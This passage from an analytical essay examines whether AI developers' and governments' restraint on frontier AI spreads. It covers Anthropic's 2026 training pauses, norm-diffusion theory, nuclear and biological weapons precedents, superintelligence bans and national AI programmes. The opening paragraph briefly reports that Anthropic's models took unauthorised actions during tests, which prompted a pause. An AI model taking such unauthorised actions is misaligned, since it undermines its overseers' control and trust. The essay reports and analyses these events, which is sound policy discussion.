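Anthropic has twice paused or delayed training since it dropped the promise. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company halted some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei attributed the delay to a need for better security and alignment, not to any incident, and might extend it. Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models until it had improved the software that detects misuse.

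The delay was partial because smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic was also a leader at the time, so its experience is better evidence of whether a company can survive a pause than of what a trailing company's pause would do for the rest of the world.

A pause can free skilled people to work on safety. During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By November it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. These people stayed at a company that wanted them to work on safety, whereas most of Inflection's staff left for one that was still building. A trailing company that wanted its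 restraint to help would have to keep its researchers and give them different work.

A company may also influence its rivals by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Amodei says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) takes this as an admission that Anthropic could raise standards from second place without pushing the frontier forward.

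Anthropic's history gives some support to that view. When it published its first scaling policy in 2023, it was smaller than OpenAI and had a less capable model. OpenAI published a comparable framework within three months, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. But they copied a method of assessing risk, which was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would have been. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

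Finally, a company that pauses can make it easier for legislators to require other companies to do the same, and can show them what burdens a pause imposes. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei would let a federal body decide when a longer pause in training was warranted.

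A pause could also warn governments that a company has seen something alarming, and the warning is more believable if the pause is expensive. In the short story *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a complete halt wipes $150–250 billion off the company's value. The real six-week delay had no such effect. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

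The delay may still have hurt Anthropic's competitive position. If Anthropic was four months ahead and its rivals carried on at full speed, a six-week delay would use up about a third of its lead. The company warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. OpenAI says its own pause in September had a "real competitive cost", but gives no figure. A trailing company with less money might find the same delay harder to survive.

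Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would be legally risky, so the delay was probably real. But rivals and regulators need to know more before relying on it. Anthropic has begun to let in outside evaluators who could eventually confirm such claims, though thezvi doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI has yet given them the full access they were promised.

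## Whether restraint spreads

A smaller state or company that does not build frontier AI removes only its own share of the danger, which is slight if it was far behind. Its decision would matter much more if others followed. Priestley hoped other countries would follow if Britain gave up nuclear weapons, but none joined Gaitskell's proposed non-nuclear club. Companies did copy Anthropic's scaling policy, but doing so did not require them to stop anything.

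### How a norm takes hold

Political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink wrote the standard account of how such examples spread. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a shared standard of appropriate behaviour, and describe three stages in its life:

1. **Emergence.** Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention.
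2. **Cascade.** Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others quickly join them, even without pressure from their own citizens. They want to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of.
3. **Habit.** People stop debating the norm. Few now ask whether women should vote.

A tipping point separates the first two stages. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848, when the American campaign began, and 1930. All of them had strong suffrage movements at home. About 48 more countries did so in the next twenty years, some without such a movement.

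Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters, because some are critical to the norm's purpose. About 60 countries supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997. France and Britain, which both made mines, came to support the ban that summer, and more than 120 countries signed the treaty in December. The norm spread even though the United States refused to sign. Finnemore and Sikkink call these ideas tentative and say that nobody can yet predict when a norm will tip.

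The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why it is hard to predict whether a behavior will spread through a group. Suppose there are ten countries. The first would renounce a weapon whatever the others did, the second would if one other country had, the third if two had, and so on. All ten would then renounce it. But if the second country waited for two others instead of one, only the first would renounce it, even though attitudes across the group would be almost the same as before.

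### Imitation and its rivals

Countries can behave alike without copying one another, so a growing list of members does not prove that restraint spreads. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Why a second country forgoes | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| It copies the first | It acts afterwards, without threats or rewards, though its own situation has not changed |
| A stronger state presses it | It acts after a threat or an offer, and wavers when the pressure ends |
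| It has no use for the weapon | It would have abstained whatever the first country did |
| The first country's restraint makes it safer | It waits for its own rivals to commit, and wants to inspect them |

The land mine treaty shows how easily a response to a shared threat can be mistaken for imitation. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They wanted to leave because all five border Russia and feared an attack after its invasion of Ukraine. They probably influenced one another's timing, since four of their defence ministers had jointly recommended withdrawal.

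According to Finnemore and Sikkink, another sign that a norm exists is that governments usually feel obliged to explain themselves when they break it, as the United States did when it defended its use of mines in Korea. India's claim that its 1974 nuclear test was peaceful suggests that a norm against new nuclear weapons existed by then.

### Nuclear renunciation since 1961

Ireland, which had no prospect of building a nuclear bomb, led the early campaign for a non-proliferation treaty. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, took the idea to the United Nations in 1958. On 4 December 1961, the General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. By then Ireland had dropped wording that would have stopped the United States from stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. Aiken succeeded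 in promoting the norm, but the treaty took almost seven more years and required a deal between the superpowers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970 with 43 members, about a third of the UN's membership at the time. It had just over 90 members five years later, 178 by 1995 and 191 today. Most of the countries that joined could not have built a bomb, and many of those that joined in the early 1990s were new states formed from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, so these totals are weaker evidence than they appear that restraint by some countries led others to follow.

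Countries that could have built a nuclear bomb give better evidence, and several of them waited for their neighbours. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty together on 2 May 1975, after agreeing on shared inspections. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious nuclear programmes, jointly renounced the bomb in 1990 and began inspecting each other's facilities. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In these cases, one country's restraint made another's more likely, mainly by giving it less reason to fear its neighbour.

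Pressure explains other cases. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory in the 1990s after the United States and Russia pressed them to, in a deal that included money and security assurances. South Africa, the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, dismantled six as its wars with its neighbours ended and apartheid collapsed.

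In March 1963, when there were four nuclear states, Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25. By the end of the 1970s, five states had declared arsenals, Israel had an undeclared one, India had tested a device and South Africa was secretly working on its first. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. But Kennedy was warning about what could happen if diplomacy failed, so his forecast does not show how many countries would have built the bomb without a norm against it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found evidence that the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained its members, but this does not show that one country's signature influenced another's.

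### Biological weapons

Britain ended its offensive biological weapons programme in the 1950s. The United States, which shared research with Britain, carried on for more than a decade. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons gave little extra advantage to a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that American work on them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

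Other governments responded quickly. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections to one in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and now has nearly 190 members. Renunciation spread much faster than it did for nuclear weapons, and it began when a leading state gave up weapons it already had.

It also allowed the worst known case of false restraint. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. In the early 1970s it created a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover for much of the work. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet officials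 had never believed Nixon. If so, the American example led the Soviet Union to sign a treaty but not to stop making the weapons.

The Soviet Union built its nuclear missiles openly and hid its biological weapons, which suggests that a norm against biological weapons existed. But a norm does little for anyone's safety if it only makes states hide their programmes.

### The 2017 nuclear ban

In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members. It took effect in January 2021, and 74 countries had joined by late 2025. That is 38% of the UN's membership, above the one-third mark, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

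The second part of Finnemore and Sikkink's theory explains this better than the first. The critical states for nuclear disarmament are those with the weapons, and none of them has joined the treaty. Almost all the treaty's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they gave up little by joining. Supporters hope the stigma will grow with time, as it did with slavery, but the treaty's first years suggest that when many states renounce something they do not have, they put little pressure on the few that have it.

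A similar treaty on superintelligence would face this problem if its main aim were to stop the United States and China. If the aim were only to stop new frontier programmes from starting, the critical states would instead be the countries that could plausibly attempt one, such as Japan, South Korea, Germany, France, Britain and Canada. If there are fifteen such countries, a third would be five. Five governments are easier to persuade than 65, though nobody has tested the one-third rule on so small a group.

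### Has any government promised to stay out?

No national government appears to have pledged not to build frontier AI or superintelligence. This is based on news searches, which could have missed a pledge that got little attention.

The only ban that a public body seems to have adopted is in Bloomington, a university city in Indiana. On 4 November 2026, all seven council members present voted to prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the mayor still had to sign the ordinance and that the council did not explain how officials would test a suspect system. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) reports that Dave Rollo, the councillor who wrote the ordinance, accepts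 that it cannot be enforced at present.

Rollo hopes hundreds of cities will pass bans like Bloomington's, so that state and national politicians have to take the subject seriously. If other cities did this, they would probably be imitating Bloomington by choice, because nobody is threatening or paying them. But Bloomington was never going to build superintelligence, so it gives up almost nothing for now, and its ban is weak evidence that a country able to build superintelligence would choose not to.

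Two bills would require more. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in September 2026 that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that it would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to such a system. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the bill would restrict work that might happen in Britain. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach. A bill like this rarely becomes law without the government's help.

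In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at 20 years in prison. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and last until a federal review process was running. As with Nixon, a leader would be giving up something valuable. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, and they will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

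Smaller states and companies could support a worldwide ban on superintelligence without accepting that they should stay out of frontier AI. A government could, for example, outlaw systems that nobody can control while paying for a model meant to match Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### National programmes

Governments have been much more willing to announce that they will build AI. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, and that "a handful" have backed theirs with money for computing power under national control.

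At least ten governments outside the United States and China have put public money into national language models: those of India, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The number is probably higher. Most of these models are far below the frontier.

No country is known to have pledged to stay out of frontier AI, perhaps a few have made serious attempts to build it, and most have done neither. A decision to stay out is hard for others to imitate if it is never announced. If Canada has privately decided that a frontier programme would be a waste of money, Australia cannot follow its example without knowing about the decision.

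By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, no norm against building exists yet, because governments see no need to excuse their national models.

### Calls for limits on other people's AI

Support for restricting AI has grown quickly since 2025, but most supporters are asking someone else to stop. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The idea appeals across party lines, but all three had left office and could not commit the United States to anything.

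Schwab and colleagues include the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 among several public warnings since 2023 that some AI capabilities are too dangerous to build. They also describe the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for an international agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Letters like these belong to the first stage of a norm's development, when campaigners try to persuade governments.

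Some people who could stop building frontier AI say they would do so only if others did. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. In Granovetter's terms, he has a high threshold, meaning that he would act only if nearly everyone else did. If all the leading developers take this view, none will go first, and they are unlikely to be waiting for a company far behind them.

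Governments became more involved on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The president of the European Commission also signed.

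The leaders asked AI companies for mandatory testing before deployment and access for independent evaluators. They also urged UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed capability thresholds. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the call did not propose a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the initial list.

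Nothing in the call would stop a signatory from building a frontier model. The Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates all signed it while funding national models. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) reaffirmed a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence", provided it was safe and widely available.

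The leaders' home countries have made little progress on control. The Trump administration and six technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord on 29 September, but Nautilus's *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that the accord does not mention slowing development.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Laws are better evidence than declarations because they can burden the country that passes them. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from nineteen countries and the European Union, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They left out defence, where some restrictions may be secret. Only 22% of the provisions they recorded were legally binding.

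They found 127 prohibitions:

| What the prohibition targets | Number |
|---|---|
| A use of AI, such as scraping facial images | 90 |
| Something an AI system is able to do | 24 |
| A harmful result | 13 |

None of these prohibitions sets a capability level at which it begins to apply, so none limits how powerful a country's models may become. Only one covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than half specify no way to detect a breach.

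The sample included eight signatories of the September call: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. They had asked companies to accept mandatory testing, but only the EU, whose law also applies in Germany, legally required developers to test their models. South Africa had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April and had no relevant measures. These countries may reasonably think that their own laws would not reach developers in California. But they could have led by example by first requiring their own developers to test their models.

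Regulation does seem to spread, at least in outline. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have addressed at least three of the four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, and several have borrowed the EU's category of "high-risk" AI systems. The Chilean government modelled a bill closely on the EU's AI Act, but companies, academics and campaign groups all opposed it at public hearings, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further. Governments have copied the EU's rules on how people use AI more readily than its duties on developers of the most powerful models, even though few of them have such developers to protect.

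Countries may also have selfish reasons to promote rules. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) looks at South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skill and ties to both superpowers. Neither superpower can easily verify the other's claims about AI, so a trusted country in between can gain influence by testing and certifying systems. It can also delay taking sides until it sees which technology and rules prevail. A country pursuing this strategy would support international standards while keeping its own options open, so its support for a UN institution would be weak evidence that it is willing to forgo frontier AI.

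### How one country's restraint could affect the next

The nuclear cases suggest that restraint spreads best between rivals that fear each other, as Argentina and Brazil did. This would help if Japan and South Korea each wanted a frontier model mainly because the other might get one. But middle powers worry much more about the United States and China, and a Japanese promise of restraint does nothing to reduce South Korea's fear of either.

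One country's restraint could encourage another to build. Suppose customers who want a supplier outside the United States and China would pay $10 billion a year in total, and a frontier programme costs $7 billion a year to run. If Japan and South Korea both built one and split the market equally, each would lose $2 billion a year. If Japan stayed out, South Korea could instead make $3 billion a year.

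Information might spread restraint more reliably than moral example. A government that seriously considered a frontier programme could publish its estimates of the cost, the chance of success and the other uses for the money. Countries in a similar position could check the figures and avoid an expensive mistake without agreeing that building would be wrong. The estimates would be most persuasive from a country that could afford to try, such as Germany or Japan.
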